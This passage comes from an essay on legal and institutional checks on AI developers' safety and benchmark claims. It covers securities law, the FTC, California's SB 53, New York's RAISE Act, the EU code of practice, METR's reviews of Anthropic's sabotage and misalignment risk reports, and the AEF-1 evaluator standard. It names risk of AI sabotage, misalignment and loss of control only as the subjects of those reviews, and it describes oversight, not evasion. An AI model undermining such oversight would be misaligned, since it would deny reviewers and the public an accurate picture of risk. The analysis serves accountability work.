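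The phrase also expresses a judgement. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Omnicare* (2015), a sincere opinion can mislead if the company leaves out facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. The equivalent for Anthropic's phrase would be leaving out internal evidence that clearly pointed the other way.

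In a lawsuit, investors could demand that evidence, including material that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. But courts normally allow such demands only after finding the complaint plausible, and investors have to write the complaint from public information. Investors therefore have difficulty suing over a half-truth when the developer has revealed too little for anyone to suspect it.

### What customers can expect

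The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, or that anyone was actually misled.

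"Scores 65%, up from 40%" would probably fail this test. A reasonable programmer would assume that both models had the same number of attempts, and might pay for an upgrade because of it. Disclosing the difference in a footnote on page 140 would be a poor defence, since the FTC warns in its policy statement that accurate text may not correct a misleading headline when people glance only at the headline. The developer's best argument would be that the claim was aimed at specialists, because the FTC judges such claims by what specialists would understand, but a launch page is open to everybody.

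The FTC also treats silence differently from a misleading statement. In *International Harvester* (1984), a manufacturer had not adequately warned farmers that hot fuel could spray out of its tractors, and the FTC found the omission unfair instead of deceptive. An unfair practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. This test is hard to meet in a complaint about a missing benchmark, but easier if a developer knows of a serious danger to users and doesn't mention it.

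In 2025, the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent tests found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, and the company had trained or tuned the underlying model only for academic writing. The FTC's order bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. The case was easy because anyone could run the detector on ordinary text and compare the result with the advertisement.

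In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The subpoenas do not mean that the FTC has found a violation, but they let it read internal results that customers cannot see, so it could compare a company's safety claims with the full record.

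### Laws written for AI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it does not cover capable models trained with less computation. Its heavier duties apply to covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 forbids any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from these models or about how the developer manages that risk. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon. It would not cover the forty-task announcement. A claim that a model refused 99% of requests for help with such weapons might break the law if the developer left out that every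 request was in English. But the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so it gives more protection to a team that omits context in haste than to one that does so to mislead.

That exemption would probably cover "Not yet by a factor of 2", since Anthropic's central estimate was below two. A lawyer could also argue that a sentence about the speed of research is not a statement about catastrophic risk.

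A large developer must publish its safety framework. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law does not specify sample sizes, numbers of attempts or error bars. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

*Fortune* reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI disputed this and said its framework was ambiguously worded. One weakness of the law is that developers write the frameworks the state judges them against, so vague wording can protect them.

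New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 prohibited large developers from knowingly making materially misleading "statements or omissions" in the documents it required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on condition that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. The Act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

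The European Union asks AI developers for much more statistical context, but they mostly provide it privately. Developers that sign the safety chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI give the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report when they put one of the most capable models on the market. The report covers evaluation results, scoring, elicitation and, where they apply, comparisons with human baselines and earlier versions. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

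Random samples directly address cherry-picking, because the developer can't choose the most reassuring transcripts. But five samples can easily miss a rare problem. The chance that at least one of them shows the problem is 83% if it affects 30% of outputs, but only about 10% if it affects 2%. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

| Law or code | What the developer must disclose | What it may withhold |
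|---|---|---|
| US securities law | To investors: required financial facts, known trends and material risks | Some confidential, immaterial terms in attached contracts |
| FTC Act | No general report, only what its claims need so as not to mislead | Anything that doesn't make its claims misleading or its conduct unfair |
| SB 53 | To the public: the framework and a report with each new model | Trade secrets and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
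| RAISE Act (from 2027) | To the public: a framework and model reports, much as in California | Broadly the same as in California |
| EU code | To the AI Office: the full Model Report. To the public: a summary, where needed to assess or reduce risks | From the Office: only what national-security law requires. From the public: commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards |

California requires a developer that redacts to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. Readers at least learn that something is missing, and an investigator can still find it later.

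Signing the EU code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the AI Act behind it is binding. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. An answer that omits a denominator could therefore be an offence, even if the provider makes no public claim.

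### METR's two tests

Regulators seldom have the staff to examine every risk report, and outside reviewers have begun to examine them at developers' invitation. In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR grades each main claim on two tests. The first, adequacy of information, requires the developer to explain its evidence clearly and leave no ambiguity that a little more information would resolve. The second, analytical rigour, requires the developer to give reasoning that supports the claim and to express the right amount of confidence in it. METR separately states whether it agrees with the claim.

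METR calls a problem minor if it is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion, significant if it adds meaningful uncertainty without changing the conclusion, and critical if it is likely to affect the conclusion. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees had significant problems of both adequacy and rigour. METR found that one sentence counted a missing answer as a negative one, a problem of adequacy that Anthropic could fix by rewording. The survey also had a single answer option for all probabilities below 50%. This was a problem of rigour, and rewording could not recover the probabilities that the employees had in mind.

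The adequacy test is close to the legal idea of a half-truth and has a similar limitation, because it starts from the claims that a developer chose to make. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave its non-public evidence out of the public version of the February 2026 report.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had gone further on this point. Anthropic gave METR the report with and without redactions and asked it to comment on the scope of the redactions, the reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. METR found the redactions reasonable and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one in the text. It also recommended that Anthropic summarise some redacted information about how much more computing power had gone into Claude Opus 4. Anthropic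 then disclosed that it had given METR an estimate.

### From vetoes to redactions

A reviewer's verdict is worth less if the developer can suppress it. METR's terms varied during 2026, and they didn't improve in a straight line:

| Review | Could the developer stop publication? | Redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February–March | No, but a company could withdraw silently | Allowed; METR noted them only if highly relevant to its conclusions |
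| Anthropic's automated-research claims, published in May | Yes | Allowed; none made |
| Anthropic's misalignment claims, October | Yes | Allowed; none made |
| Speed of Anthropic's research, November | METR lists only a right to redact | Allowed; most of the key evidence removed |

When a developer can veto the publication of outside reviews, readers see only the reviews it approved, which is the same problem that unpublished drug trials create. Anthropic reduced this problem in the spring by letting METR say publicly throughout its review that the review was under way. If the review had never been published, readers could have drawn their own conclusions, as they can when a registered trial's results never appear. METR could also say whether Anthropic had made redactions.

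METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the companies had the right to approve the report, but each could have left the pilot without the public knowing, until it approved the use of its private information. The report would look the same if a fifth company had joined and left before giving that approval.

METR stands by its conclusions from the pilot, but it was unusually open about what it left out. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither firmly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. And it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so readers can't rely on the report to judge which one is safest.

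Readers may also not learn about problems that a developer fixes before publication. An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the published review listed nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic had improved its report. In March 2026, METR (2026) instead published two reviews of another Anthropic report, one of the public version and one of a revised version that METR expected to replace it. Publishing both lets readers see what the outside criticism changed, and credits the developer for the fix while keeping the original mistake on record.

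By October, the old terms of review were being replaced. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe a fairly light review based only on Anthropic's internal report, and say they expect different terms in future. Anthropic had just announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access like an employee's. In a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 春夏冬 (2026) writes that the team's six members have nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

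Anthropic redacted nothing from the earlier reviews, when it had a veto, but redacted a great deal in November. The most likely reason is that the earlier reviews rested mostly on summaries and answers to questions, while the November team saw detailed data on how Anthropic trains its models. Deeper access gives a reviewer better evidence, but more of that evidence will be too sensitive to publish.

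### A standard for evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testing organisations, has tried to set minimum terms for outside testing in a standard called AEF-1. It covers access, conflicts of interest, the evaluator's control over its analysis, openness about methods, and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, has published how it applies each part. SecureBio asks for a version of the model without safety filters, because a low score may otherwise show only that the filters worked. It discloses who paid for a test, never accepts payment that depends on the result, and says when it had too little access to judge something.

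SecureBio's redaction rules are stricter than a general right to remove non-public information. Developers may point out confidential business information, but they may not conceal poor performance or unfavourable findings. SecureBio also discloses whether a redaction materially affects its conclusions. The rule can be hard to apply because one fact can be both a trade secret and an embarrassment, such as a training method that made a model less safe.

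SecureBio also publishes its own report alongside the developer's when public disclosure is appropriate, to keep its findings from being taken out of context. If a system card mentions only the reassuring results of an outside test, readers can then find the rest in SecureBio's report. But AEF-1 binds the evaluators that adopt it and does not require any developer to hire one.

### The limits of private access

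The strongest argument for reviewers with private access is that they have found things no public reader could, such as the missing survey answer and the private estimate just below two. They do best when they can see the full list of tests, not just the results a developer offers. Suppose a developer ran 60 tests and left six bad results out of its report. A reviewer who picks ten tests at random from the full list has a 68% chance of finding at least one of the six, compared with no chance if they pick from the 54 in the report.

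Employee-like access should make gaps harder to hide, because reviewers can look for results themselves. But even during the assessment published in November, Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, according to Brinsa.

The public then has to trust the reviewer. METR acknowledged that the November redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". This reliance is more uncomfortable because METR's team was not unanimous and outsiders can't check which side had the better argument.

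METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, thinks talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. Financial auditors compare accounts with settled rules, but *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies' claims are mostly too vague to verify or refute. Cotra therefore wants reviewers to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that scientists can form their own views. This would also expose weak or overly friendly evaluators, who could escape notice if they published only a verdict.

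Anthropic objects that some evidence would help malicious actors or competitors, and even Cotra accepts some redactions. For instance, METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code.

Two reviewers from separate organisations could examine evidence that has to stay secret and publish their conclusions independently. If they disagreed, the public would know not to rely too heavily on either conclusion. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should obtain the full METR report and subpoena Anthropic for what else it knows. Legislators would depend less than METR does on the company's goodwill, but they would need technical help to notice a missing baseline.
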